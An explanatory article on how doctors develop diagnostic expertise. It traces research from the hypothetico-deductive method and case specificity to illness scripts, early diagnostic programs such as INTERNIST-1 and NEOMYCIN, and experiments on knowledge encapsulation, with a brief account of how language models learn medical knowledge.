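# Illness scripts and knowledge encapsulation: how doctors develop diagnostic expertise, and what this implies for AI systems that imitate clinical reasoning

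## What does a doctor have to do to reach a diagnosis, and why did researchers turn from reasoning skill to knowledge?

Illness scripts and knowledge encapsulation are linked ideas from cognitive psychology about how doctors become good at diagnosis, which means finding the disease that explains a patient's troubles. An illness script is what a doctor has learned to expect of a disease: who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body, and what signs and symptoms follow. Encapsulation means condensing detailed medical science into a few broader clinical concepts that explain the same findings. Both ideas took shape in the 1980s and early 1990s, after researchers looked for a general reasoning skill that sets expert doctors apart from students and failed to find one. Researchers can now also use these ideas to ask what language models (AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text)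 know about disease, and whether those models can apply that knowledge to a patient.

### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

A 54-year-old man comes to a clinic with a painful, swollen knee. It was fine when he went to bed, but the pain woke him in the night and is the worst he has ever had. The same thing happened to this knee nine months ago and two years ago, and it gave him no trouble in between. The patient comes from *Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning*, a guide for people who teach young doctors. The rest of the visit, as told here, is invented but ordinary.

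The pain that brings him in is his complaint. It is also a symptom, something a patient feels and reports. A sign is something the doctor can observe or measure, such as heat over the joint or a raised temperature. While the patient is still talking, the doctor starts a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings. The list includes gout, a disease in which crystals of uric acid inflame a joint. It also includes an injury and a bacterial infection of the joint, which is less likely but can ruin the knee within days.

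The doctor uses the list to decide what to do next. She asks about a fall, fever, and drugs that raise uric acid, then examines the knee and draws fluid from it with a needle. The laboratory finds uric acid crystals and no bacteria, so she diagnoses gout.

Much of the work in this visit was choosing what to find out. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* notes that clinicians take this work for granted and outsiders may not notice it. The paper describes "premature closure", settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to exclude the others, as a common cause of error. A vignette, the short written case used in many experiments and examinations, gives the reader most of the findings already collected.

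*Sim 3. Testing diagnostic hypotheses* explains that the answer to a well-aimed question usually only changes the probability of a disease, as a laboratory test does. The standard rule for calculating this change is Bayes's theorem. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds of the disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the finding is in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of gout at one in four, or odds of 1 to 3, and then learns of a finding that is six times as common with gout as without it. The odds become 6 to 3, a chance of two in three. Doctors ought to reason this way, but Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, think that probably only a minority of clinicians do so in daily practice.

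The doctor in this story relied mostly on clinical knowledge, or knowledge of how diseases appear in patients. For example, gout comes in sudden attacks, often in one joint, separated by months without symptoms. Biomedical knowledge covers the body's mechanisms, such as why uric acid forms crystals and how white blood cells react to them. Medical students spend years learning these mechanisms, yet the doctor could handle the visit well while hardly thinking about them.

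### The search for a general skill

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University in Canada began to observe what doctors do in visits like this. The Michigan group expected doctors to diagnose by using general problem-solving strategies that do not depend on the subject. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed that people solve problems this way, and *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) traces how Arthur Elstein and Lee Shulman brought the idea into medicine. If diagnosis were a general skill, medical schools could teach it directly, and a doctor who had it would do well with almost any patient.

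Both groups used simulated patients, people who have learned to present the same case the same way each time. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that the Michigan researchers asked experienced clinicians and students to think aloud during the visit. At McMaster, the participants watched a videotape of their own consultation afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking.

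The two groups arrived at the same description, which they called the hypothetico-deductive method. It became widely known through the Michigan group's book, *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). Within a few minutes, the doctor forms a small number of diagnostic hypotheses. The doctor then looks for the findings that should be present if each hypothesis is true, and keeps or drops hypotheses as the answers come in. *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1998) reports the Michigan group's result that in about 90% of consultations, a first hypothesis appears as soon as the patient has stated the main complaint.

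Most of the early work had dealt with specialists, so the McMaster group tested whether the findings held for ordinary practitioners. In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) randomly selected 18 family physicians and 19 general internists and studied 62 of their encounters with simulated patients, using four problems. These doctors too formed several hypotheses early and let them guide their questions, rather than completing a routine inquiry before deciding. How promptly and accurately they formed the hypotheses was closely related to whether the final diagnosis was right.

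Students did this too, though it had looked like the skill the researchers had hoped for. According to Norman, people at every level were doing about the same thing, and the experts produced better hypotheses, but no more of them and no faster.

The clearest evidence comes from a study that followed students over time. Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, compared three classes of students with a group of doctors, and also observed 22 students once a year from before their hospital training until their first year after graduation. Each time, they coded the student's encounter with a simulated patient into a set of measures of the reasoning process, and scored the outcome separately. Diagnoses and treatment decisions improved with education, but most of the process measures did not change. Of those that did, only the score for the content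 of the student's hypotheses also tracked the outcome, and that score is hardly a measure of process.

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at McMaster, had earlier formed a different impression when he watched students, trainees and neurologists with simulated patients. In the preface to *Problem-Based Learning* (Barrows and Tamblyn, 1980), he recalls that most of the students and trainees "did not seem to think at all": some collected data by ritual and tried to add it up afterwards, and others seized on a diagnosis from one symptom. Elstein and Schwarz also write that some novices struggle to move from collecting data to considering possibilities. But the result from Neufeld and colleagues (Barrows among them) deserves more weight, even with only 22 students in the long-term part, because they followed the same people for years and coded what they did, whereas Barrows was recalling one early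 study.

Accounts of what the Michigan group found also differ. Servant-Miklos writes that there was no evidence that experts were better than novices at generating hypotheses. Norman reports that the experts' hypotheses were of higher quality, as do Elstein and Schwarz. Both can be true if "better at generating" refers to the number and speed of the hypotheses. A student and a specialist may each have three ideas about the swollen knee within a minute, but the specialist's three are more likely to include the right one.

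### Why success on one case says little about the next

The other result came from comparing the same person's performance on different patients. Norman reports that performance on one problem typically correlated only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance on another, whereas a general skill should carry over from a case of chest pain to a case of anaemia. Squaring these correlations shows that one score accounts for only about 1% to 9% of the variation in the other. Elstein called this finding content specificity, though most writers now call it case specificity. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, add that it holds even when both cases come from the same specialty.

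Scores on different cases may correlate weakly because the cases need different knowledge, and a doctor who knows a lot about hearts may know little about blood. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985) tested it in *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving* by giving trainees and students simulated patients whose problems varied in content, with the same problem included twice. Three of the four scores correlated poorly even between the two presentations of the same problem, and the correlations were unrelated to how much the content differed. If a person's score changes that much between two attempts at the same problem, a weak correlation between different problems is to be expected, whatever the person knows.

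Later work on examinations points the same way. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three Canadian examinations that 6,342 graduating students had taken, each with about 35 written cases and one or more questions per case. About 80% of the error in the scores came from students doing unevenly across questions about the same case, rather than across cases. A student who chose the right test for a patient could easily miss the right treatment for that same patient. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study of a practical examination, likewise attributes no more than about 2% of the variation to cases. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, raise the possibility that case specificity is partly an artefact of measurement. Scores for clinical skill are far less precise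 than measurements of length, so psychologists may have based theories of reasoning on error.

We cannot conclude from noisy scores that each case draws on its own store of knowledge. The noise is also no reason to return to the idea of a general reasoning skill, because nobody had found a stable measure of one that rose with experience. The stronger evidence for turning to knowledge is therefore the other result, that diagnoses improve through training while the visible reasoning process does not change.

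Participants in the 1985 experiment also took a multiple-choice test with questions on each of the diagnoses in the cases, and their results were unrelated to any of the problem-solving scores. If knowledge is what matters, it cannot simply be the number of facts a person can pick out on a test. Custers and colleagues write that less experienced people can recall and recognise the important features of a patient with a given disease, but have difficulty using that information to diagnose. For example, someone who can state what they know about gout may still not think of it when a man describes his knee.

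### From process to structure

Research on chess gave researchers a model for what to look for instead of general reasoning skill. Norman recounts that strong players who see a position from the middle of a game for five seconds can put about 80% of the pieces back in place, and that by one estimate a master has some 50,000 positions in memory. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, had also found that chess masters were mediocre at checkers, which suggests that their skill did not come from a general gift for solving problems. Servant-Miklos shows that this example influenced Henk Schmidt, a psychologist at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. By 1979, Schmidt held that students and doctors generate hypotheses automatically and in the same way, so nobody can train this ability separately from its content.

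Barrows disagreed, and the two argued for years over what medical schools should teach. In 1977 McMaster adopted the approach Barrows favoured, with a curriculum centred on solving patient problems. It switched to a more content-oriented curriculum in 1993, after high failure rates in the national examination. This was not a controlled test, since students in different decades differ in many other ways. Elstein's own change of mind is perhaps stronger evidence. In 2002 Elstein and Schwarz concluded that diagnostic accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of content, and that one can separate problem-solving skill from content in analysis but not in practice.

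Schmidt and Rikers (2007), in *How expertise develops in medicine*, name the two kinds of explanation. Processing theories, of which the hypothetico-deductive method is the best known, attribute expertise to the way doctors handle information about the patient. Structure theories attribute it to the way knowledge is organised in memory, since the hypotheses come from that knowledge. Structure theorists disagree about what that organisation is. Alan Lesgold's group emphasised rich networks of biomedical cause and effect, while Schmidt and Rikers argue that such networks belong to an early stage and that experience reorganises them, first by encapsulation and then into illness scripts.

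Researchers did not stop studying the reasoning process. Elstein and Schwarz propose that doctors recognise easy cases directly and test hypotheses systematically only in difficult ones, and that which cases are easy depends on what the doctor already knows. This also changes how to interpret the early finding that students and experts both form hypotheses and check them. That description is loose, and a hypothesis formed within seconds may come more from recognition than from deduction.

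Norman warns that all theories of knowledge structure face the same problem. Experts probably know more of everything in their field, including mechanisms, rare diseases, how common diseases are, and past patients. Showing that they have more of one kind of knowledge is therefore not enough to show that this kind makes them good at diagnosis. An experiment has to show that the knowledge contributes to their diagnoses.

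A language model learns about disease from text, without seeing any patients. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, some of it medical, adjusting its internal numerical settings slightly after each attempt. To predict well how a passage about a sudden, swollen knee continues, the model has to pick up which diseases and findings go together. Developers then train it further on sample answers written by people, judgements of which of two answers is better, and problems with checkable solutions, where the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer, and each word of it becomes part of the input for the words that follow. The model acquires whatever organisation its medical knowledge has during training, without anyone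 having to enter gout as a record with slots for age, mechanism and symptoms.

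## What is an illness script, and where did the idea come from?

Once researchers attributed diagnostic skill to how doctors organise their knowledge, they needed a way to describe that organisation. They adopted the script as one such description. Researchers outside medicine had devised it in the 1970s to explain how a reader, or a computer program, can understand a short story that leaves most things out.

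### What people know about restaurants

*Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) gives a three-sentence example in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers can easily say what John ate or whether he got a bill, though the story mentions neither eating nor a bill. They answer from what they already know about restaurants.

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, working at Yale, proposed in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) that people keep this kind of knowledge in scripts. The paper also introduced SAM, a program that used scripts to understand text. Their 1977 book, *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding*, treats making sense of the world as a problem that people and machines share, "each in their own way".

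In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank defines a script as a structure made up of slots, with requirements on what can fill them. The restaurant script has slots for a customer, a server, the food and the way of paying, and it runs from entering through ordering and eating to leaving. The server can be a man or a woman of almost any age but, as Bower and colleagues note, not somebody in a suit of armour. What fills one slot also affects the others. In a cafeteria, customers fetch their own food, so nobody takes their order. When a story leaves a slot empty, the reader fills it with whatever is usual, which is called the slot's default value. Filling in a general script with the stated facts and the defaults is called instantiation.

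A script comes to mind as a whole. Schank shows this with a story that begins with John walking into a restaurant and then mentions "the waitress", with the definite article, though no waitress has been introduced. The right cue has to activate the script, since a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant should not make readers expect a menu. Scripts also cover only familiar situations. Schank imagines a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers have no script for this, so they have to infer his plan from general knowledge of goals and ways to reach them.

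Bower and colleagues tested whether people share such scripts. They asked 33 Stanford students to list about 20 things that people generally do when they eat at a restaurant. Of the 730 actions on the lists, only four were listed by just one student. Stanford undergraduates are a fairly uniform group, so a more varied one might agree less. In further experiments, readers used their scripts to fill gaps in stories, and tended to confuse actions that a story had only implied with actions it had stated. When a story told familiar actions out of order, they tended to recall them in the usual order. A doctor who fills gaps in a patient's history with what usually happens risks confusing those assumptions with what the patient reported.

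### From events to diseases

In 1984 Paul Feltovich, a psychologist, and Howard Barrows, the McMaster neurologist, applied the idea to disease. Their illness script has three parts, which Custers and colleagues set out in causal order. Enabling conditions are facts about a person's background, such as age, sex, occupation, medicines and earlier illness, that change the probability of getting the disease. They contribute to the fault, which is the malfunction in the body that constitutes the disease. The fault produces the consequences, which are the patient's complaints, signs and symptoms. Custers and colleagues assume that doctors have a script for every disease they know, and that how much of each script they have filled in depends on their experience with the disease.

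People follow a restaurant script to get a meal, whereas an illness script describes a process, such as shingles, that nobody carries out as a plan. The illness script also has no slots for actors. Doctor and patient do follow a social script for the medical consultation, but that is separate knowledge. Like the restaurant script, an illness script has slots with default values, is activated as a whole, and includes a typical order of events that lets the doctor predict what will come next.

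Researchers disagree about whether doctors store these scripts or build them. According to Charlin, Tardif and Boshuizen (2000), in *Scripts and Medical Diagnostic Knowledge*, Feltovich and Barrows meant a temporary mental model that the doctor builds for each patient, partly by reasoning about causes. Charlin and colleagues take a script to be something the doctor has already stored. A few early clues activate it almost unconsciously, and it works by association in memory. If doctors build scripts by causal reasoning, they should use knowledge of mechanisms in ordinary diagnoses, whereas with stored scripts they could do without it. Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990), in *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise*, chose the stored version and argued that experts' scripts contain relatively little about the causes of symptoms but a great deal about consequences and circumstances. Most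 later work uses the term for stored scripts.

Some evidence suggests that doctors hold disease knowledge in a script-like order. Charlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coughlin and Patel, who gave students and physicians written case histories, some in a sensible order and some scrambled. The physicians recalled both versions in the same order, much as Bower's readers did with everyday stories, while the students' recall was much less organised. This shows how the physicians' knowledge is arranged, but not that the arrangement helps them find the right diagnosis.

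### Shingles, written out

Shingles, or herpes zoster, is a painful rash that the chickenpox virus causes years after the original infection. Custers and colleagues asked students and doctors to describe it, and the excerpts they published differ in emphasis. One person described an elderly man or woman, a bit emaciated, probably with other illnesses. Another explained how the virus settles in the nerves after childhood chickenpox. A third described belt-shaped pain on one side, with redness and blisters. A fourth focused on treatment and how hard the disease is to recognise early on, adding that patients with vague, unexplained pains are asked to come back the next day.

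Together with ordinary textbook knowledge, these descriptions give a fairly complete script:

| Part | Slot | Default | Other values that fit | Values that point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Age | Over 60 | Younger adult | – |
| | Earlier illness | Chickenpox in childhood | Chickenpox so mild that the patient has forgotten it | – |
| | Resistance to infection | Somewhat low, because of age or poor health | Normal, or very low during cancer treatment | – |
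| Fault | What goes wrong | Virus lying dormant in a nerve becomes active and spreads to the skin that the nerve serves | – | – |
| Consequences | Place of the pain | A strip on one side of the chest | One side of the face, or a limb | Both sides of the body |
| | Kind of pain | Burning, unrelated to effort | Tingling, itching, stabbing | Pain that comes with exertion and goes with rest |
| | Rash | Red, with small blisters, in the same strip | None yet, in the first days | All over the body |
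| | Course | Pain first, rash within days, healing within weeks | Pain that lasts for months after the rash | – |

Here too, what fills one slot affects what to expect in another. A rash all over the body counts against shingles in a healthy person, but less so in someone with a weakened immune system.

Suppose a 67-year-old man tells his doctor he has had a terrible pain in a strip on the left side of his chest for two days. His age and the location of the pain activate her shingles script, and with it everything else in the table. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, write that this step generally happens without the doctor being aware of it, and that the cues include what the doctor sees as well as what the patient reports.

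She then looks more deliberately for facts to fill the slots. She asks whether the pain burns, and it does. She examines his chest and finds no rash, which is acceptable this early. She does not ask about chickenpox because nearly everyone his age has had it, so she assumes the default. Similarly, Charlin and colleagues describe a doctor who finds a suddenly blocked nose and pus draining from the sinus, and assumes the cheekbone is tender without tapping it to check.

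Then the man mentions that the pain comes on when he climbs the stairs and fades when he sits down. Shingles does not behave like this, but angina, the chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood, does. The doctor now thinks of the angina script. In the account by Charlin and colleagues, a value that a script cannot accept leads the doctor to reject that script and activates or strengthens others. Lubarsky and colleagues describe a less abrupt change. When a patient who seems to have migraine turns out to have a fever, the doctor thinks of a brain abscess as well, and weighs further findings against both scripts. Their description seems to fit this case better, since angina seldom keeps to a narrow strip and neither script fits the man perfectly. The doctor records his heart's electrical activity at once, because missing a heart problem would be the more dangerous mistake.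 The tracing shows that the heart is short of blood. She now has an instantiated angina script, with the man's age, his pain on the stairs and his tracing in the slots.

### One sentence about the patient

The doctor's version of what the patient has said activates a script more than the patient's exact words do. This version, called the problem representation, summarizes the case in a sentence or so of medical language. The doctor often forms it silently and revises it as the visit goes on. A doctor could summarize the man with chest pain as "an older man with two days of burning pain in a strip on one side of the chest" or as "an older man with new chest pain on exertion that rest relieves". Both summaries are true, but the first suggests shingles and the second suggests a heart problem.

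Good summaries use abstract terms. A doctor summarizes the knee patient's story, which includes earlier attacks nine months and two years ago, as a sudden, recurrent inflammation of a single joint. "Sudden", "recurrent" and "single" each have an opposite (gradual, first-time, many joints) that would suggest other diseases, and doctors learn about diseases in such terms. Charlin and colleagues report Georges Bordage's finding that the better diagnosticians translate signs and symptoms into abstract qualities, which they compare and contrast. Weaker students worked from disconnected lists of signs and symptoms, adding and dropping diseases as each sign or symptom came up.

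Charlin and colleagues also write that students asked to summarise a patient tend to recite endless data, whereas experienced clinicians pick out what matters. The clinicians may do this well because a script is already active. A doctor who suspects gout, for example, knows that the number of affected joints matters. Practice in summarising may therefore help students less if they have no script to guide their choice of facts. Written vignettes hide this difficulty because the writer has usually chosen the relevant facts already and put them into medical words.

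### Disease knowledge entered by hand

Custers (2015), in *Thirty years of illness scripts*, traces the entry of scripts into medicine to efforts to build diagnostic systems in artificial intelligence. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe these efforts from the builders' point of view. In the 1960s, researchers tried flow charts, Boolean algebra and other formal methods, which had little or no practical value outside very narrow areas of medicine. In the early 1970s, they began to study how experienced clinicians solve problems, using the same kind of observation as the Michigan group, and tried to build programs that worked similarly.

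One of these was the Present Illness Program, which Stephen Pauker, Anthony Gorry, Jerome Kassirer and William Schwartz published in 1976. It simulated the opening part of a consultation, when the doctor finds out what has been happening to the patient. Its developers wrote a profile of expected findings for each disease, and the program matched the patient against the profiles and ranked the possible diagnoses by score. In some ways a profile resembles a script, because a finding in the patient calls up a whole set of expectations. But the program treated all diseases as competing explanations, so it did badly when a patient had two at once, as Schwartz and colleagues later wrote.

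INTERNIST-1 was far larger. Jack Myers, a professor of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, started the project after stepping down as chair of his department in 1970. He writes in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he did so because internal medicine had become too big for one person to know, and because busy doctors who knew the relevant facts often failed to consider the right diagnosis, particularly if the disease was unusual. In script terms, these doctors had the right script but did not activate it. Myers went through dozens of published cases with Harry Pople, a computer scientist, explaining at each step what a finding meant and why it made him consider a disease.

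By 1982, the knowledge base represented 15 person-years of work and held more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the team scored the findings. Each finding in a profile had an evoking strength from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggests that disease, and a frequency from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also had an import from 1 to 5, for how much it needs explaining in any patient. The team judged these scores from the literature and experts' advice, because in most cases no measurements existed.

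The program turned these ratings into points. Each finding the patient had added 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points to a disease's score as the finding's evoking strength rose from 0 to 5. An expected finding that was absent subtracted between 1 and 30 points, depending on its frequency, and a finding that the disease did not explain subtracted between 2 and 40, depending on its import. Suppose a patient had long-standing alcoholism (10 points), tenderness over the liver (10) and yellow skin (4). Alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, would score 24. Fever is common in this disease, so its absence would lower the score by 15 points to 9, and one unexplained finding of medium importance would lower it to −1. A low score did not by itself rule a disease out, because the program compared each disease with its nearest competitor.

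INTERNIST-1 also had a rule for deciding which diseases compete. Two diseases are competitors if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them does alone. Otherwise, the patient may have both. This rule let the program handle several diseases in one patient, which the Present Illness Program did badly.

Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital that had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed them about as well as the hospital's clinicians but less well than the experts who discussed the cases for the journal. This was a remarkable result for a program that worked by adding up points, but Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for use with patients. It sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it could not explain its conclusions. Users also had to do some of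 the work discussed above by turning the patient's story into medical terms. Myers recalls that they had to enter "abdomen pain right upper quadrant" in exactly that form. If the team had forgotten to list a finding in a disease's profile, the program treated the disease as never causing it and counted the finding against that diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was right.

NEOMYCIN grew out of problems William Clancey found when he tried to teach with the if-then rules of its predecessor, MYCIN, which advised on treating infections (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981). MYCIN could confirm and refine a diagnosis of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, but its user had to suspect meningitis first and order the test of spinal fluid. The rules also left some knowledge implicit. By one rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis was at least 17 and an alcoholic, a particular bacterium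 was a likely cause. The age limit kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but nothing in MYCIN recorded that reason.

Clancey and Letsinger split such rules into separate parts. They added trigger rules, such as one that makes the program consider meningitis when a patient has a stiff neck and a headache, and follow-up questions about how the illness has developed. They stored a hierarchy of causes, rules linking causes to effects, and descriptions of diseases by location, extent and duration. They also drew on Feltovich's psychological research in *LCS* on "logical competitor sets", groups of diseases that a doctor should consider together. In their sample run, the user enters the case of a four-year-old boy with double vision. The program adds meningitis to its list and asks how long the symptoms have lasted. When told 13 days, it rates chronic meningitis as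 more likely and acute meningitis as less likely. The demonstration had only one or two rules for most hypotheses, so it doesn't show how accurate the program would have been.

INTERNIST-1 included enabling conditions but made little use of them. Its profile for alcoholic hepatitis gives age and sex an evoking strength of 0, the same as loss of appetite. This is sensible for each finding alone, because being male does not suggest any particular disease. But the doctor in the shingles example used the man's age together with the strip of pain, and a program that scores each finding separately cannot give the combination its own weight. The profiles also left out the order of events. Myers wrote in 1987 that dealing with time in a disease was still an unsolved problem.

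The programs that matched patients to profiles were the worst at representing the fault, the underlying malfunction in the body. INTERNIST-1 did include some mechanism, since Miller and colleagues entered states such as heart failure as if they were diseases and recorded about 2,600 links between diagnoses, some of them causal. But its alcoholic hepatitis profile doesn't explain how drinking injures the liver or why an injured liver turns the skin yellow. Schwartz and colleagues saw this lack of mechanism as the key deficiency of most of these programs, and the reason they could not handle a disease that changed over time or altered the course of another.

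The omission was partly deliberate. Pople's first version had included a lot of anatomy and physiology, and it was very slow and often got stuck in loops. Myers decided that diagnosticians use such knowledge in only a minority of cases and that it otherwise stays "subconscious". This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues, who believed that experts' scripts contain little about causes, so a program might lose little by leaving mechanisms out of routine cases. But the 19 test cases were hard, and Schwartz and colleagues argue that experts rely considerably on causal reasoning in hard cases. Programs that reasoned causally about every case in full detail were too slow to be practical. One solution was to start with simple associations and move to detailed mechanisms only when the associations failed.

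## What happens to a doctor's textbook science as experience grows?

When Jack Myers left most mechanisms out of INTERNIST-1, he assumed that doctors seldom need them to make a diagnosis. Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 1990 that the science doctors learned as students stays in their memory but changes its form. In their theory, practice reorganises this knowledge more than once as well as adding to it, so a student and an experienced doctor use different kinds of knowledge on the same patient.

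### The four stages

*On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes how this change happens. In the early years of medical school, students build large networks of causes and effects that link diseases to processes in the body. When they see a patient, they try to connect the findings to mechanisms one by one. This is slow and error-prone, since they do not yet see which findings belong together. Because they attend to so much detail, advanced students also remember more of a written case than specialists do.

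As students repeatedly apply their knowledge, above all to patients, they start to take shortcuts. After seeing several similar patients on a heart ward, a student can make sense of the next one using a few broader concepts, without having to reason from the failing heart to the swollen ankles. This second stage is called encapsulation. In the third stage, the doctor's knowledge takes the form of illness scripts. The encapsulated mechanism becomes the part of the script that describes the fault, and practice adds the enabling conditions. In the fourth stage, the doctor remembers scripts filled in for particular patients and uses them to help recognise similar patients.

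Schmidt and Boshuizen compare a doctor's knowledge to sediment. Each stage leaves a layer, and the older layers remain usable. Doctors normally work from the most recent layers and go back to mechanisms when no script or remembered patient fits the case.

### Packing a mechanism into a concept

Schmidt and Rikers illustrate encapsulation with a young man who comes to an emergency room with shaking chills and a temperature of 41°C. He is sweating, exhausted and short of breath when he climbs stairs. His pulse is 124, his blood pressure is 110/40, and he has needle marks inside his left elbow. A sixth-year medical student explains that dirty needles let bacteria into the blood, that the body responds with antibodies, and that this response causes the fever, chills, sweating and exhaustion. The student adds that the bacteria release toxins that widen the arteries, which lowers the blood pressure.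 An internist says only that the man has developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from using contaminated needles.

The student's explanation is longer but no better. Antibodies, for instance, don't explain the fever well, because it comes mainly from signalling substances that immune cells release. The internist's one word covers the same findings, so it encapsulates the student's whole chain of explanation.

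Whether one concept can explain all the findings depends on the patient. Schmidt and Rikers shortened the case. In the full version, which Patel, Evans and Chawla also used in *Predictive Versus Diagnostic Reasoning in the Application of Biomedical Knowledge* (1987), the man has a heart murmur and recently lost the sight of one eye for about 45 seconds. He has an infected heart valve, and sepsis alone does not account for those findings. Schmidt and Boshuizen report that internists explaining a case of this disease relied on a few condensed concepts: sepsis, a leaking aortic valve, and emboli (clumps of material that break loose and block blood vessels elsewhere). The internists did not mention bacteria, or how bacteria enter the bloodstream and settle on the valve.

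*Knowledge Development and Restructuring in the Domain of Medicine* (Boshuizen, Schmidt and colleagues, 1995) compares a fourth-year student and a family doctor thinking aloud about a man with an inflamed prostate. The student reasoned about where the organs lie, how gravity presses on them and how a swollen prostate narrows the urethra, and also considered more than ten other organs. The doctor referred to anatomy only once and instead used concepts such as urine retention, which covers the swelling, the blocked flow, the stretched bladder and the man's difficulty in passing urine.

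An encapsulating concept need not be more abstract than the ones it replaces. Boshuizen and colleagues use the word "mammal" to explain how encapsulating knowledge differs from grouping things under a heading. "Mammal" encapsulates the knowledge that some animals keep a steady body temperature, have more or less furry skin and feed their live-born young on milk. Merely being a heading for dogs, whales and bats would not make it an encapsulating concept. In the same way, "urine retention" summarises a process that produces symptoms, rather than just grouping the symptoms together.

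Encapsulation resembles two older ideas in cognitive science. One is chunking, as in Soar, a program by John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell. When Soar solves part of a problem, it stores the result as a new rule and can skip the search next time. The other is John Anderson's knowledge compilation, in which facts that a learner has to apply step by step turn into procedures that run without them, much as an experienced driver changes gear without recalling the instructions. Schmidt and Boshuizen accept the likeness, since all three reduce the searching needed to reach an answer, but they chose a new word to stress that the original knowledge remains accessible. Boshuizen and colleagues add that a person can still state an encapsulated concept, whereas Anderson's learner ends up with a procedure.

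Going back from the concept to the detailed mechanism is called unfolding. An internist can unfold "sepsis" into toxins and widened arteries when a student asks why the blood pressure is low, or when the usual treatment fails and she has to work out why. This ability is evidence that experienced doctors have encapsulated the detailed knowledge rather than forgotten it.

### Lost, unused or encapsulated?

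Experienced doctors who think aloud about a routine case rarely mention biomedical concepts, though students mention them often. Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt saw three possible reasons. Doctors may have lost the ability to retrieve much of their biomedical knowledge. They may still have it but use it only when asked for it directly. Or they may have encapsulated it, so that the clinical concepts they use are still linked to the biomedical mechanisms.

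To decide between these explanations, they ran an experiment that they published in full in 1992. *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin, 1988) had already given the main results. The 20 participants were six second-year students, four fourth-year students, five fifth-year students with some hospital experience, and five family doctors. They thought aloud as they read cards, one at a time, about a 38-year-old unemployed man with a history of depression and alcohol abuse. He had had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, a year earlier and now had severe pain in the upper abdomen. (The 1988 paper describes 48 cards and a chronic, relapsing form of the disease, while the 1993 review describes 20 cards and an acute attack.) Afterwards, the participants explained what was going wrong in the man's body.

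The researchers rewrote the thinking aloud as if-then rules. One doctor, for example, noted the continuous pain, the earlier pancreatitis, the possibility that the man was still drinking and his mental problems, and thought first of the pancreas and the liver. The doctor also considered cancer less likely because the man was only 38. The researchers then drew the later explanation as a network of linked concepts and measured how many concepts it shared with the rules. For experienced doctors, each of the three explanations leads to a different combination of results:

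| What happens to biomedical knowledge | Mechanisms mentioned while thinking aloud | Mechanisms in the later explanation | Overlap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors lose it | Few | Few | No clear expectation |
| Doctors keep it but do not use it | Few | Many | Little or none |
| Doctors encapsulate it | Few | Many | More than in students |

The results matched the last row. Students generally mentioned more biomedical ideas while thinking aloud, but the family doctors gave the most extensive explanations afterwards, so they had not lost the knowledge. The overlap between the concepts used in thinking aloud and those used in explaining the disease rose from 14.9% among the second-year students to 56.2% among the doctors. If the doctors had kept their biomedical knowledge but not used it to diagnose, the overlap would have been low.

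The increase is large and statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But it comes from five doctors, whom the 1988 paper describes as having the expertise of a family physician with four years in practice, and from one patient with one disease. The overlap could also be higher because a family doctor explaining pancreatitis simply repeats the clinical concepts he has just used, which could happen even if his biomedical knowledge had played no part in the diagnosis. The doctors' larger networks also gave their concepts more chances to match. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that doctors don't lose their biomedical knowledge, but weaker evidence that they use it in diagnosis.

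The 1995 paper by Boshuizen and colleagues tested a different consequence of the theory. They gave two written cases, one of liver cirrhosis and one of a hormone-producing tumour of the adrenal gland, to 24 students in each of the second, fourth and sixth years and to 24 internists. For each case, the researchers had written a model explanation with the smallest set of concepts that accounted for all the findings. Participants' use of these concepts rose steadily with experience. Their use of more detailed biomedical concepts rose at first and then fell, and was highest among advanced students. This pattern is expected if people first acquire details and then condense them. The study is better evidence for the change in form because it covers many more people and two diseases.

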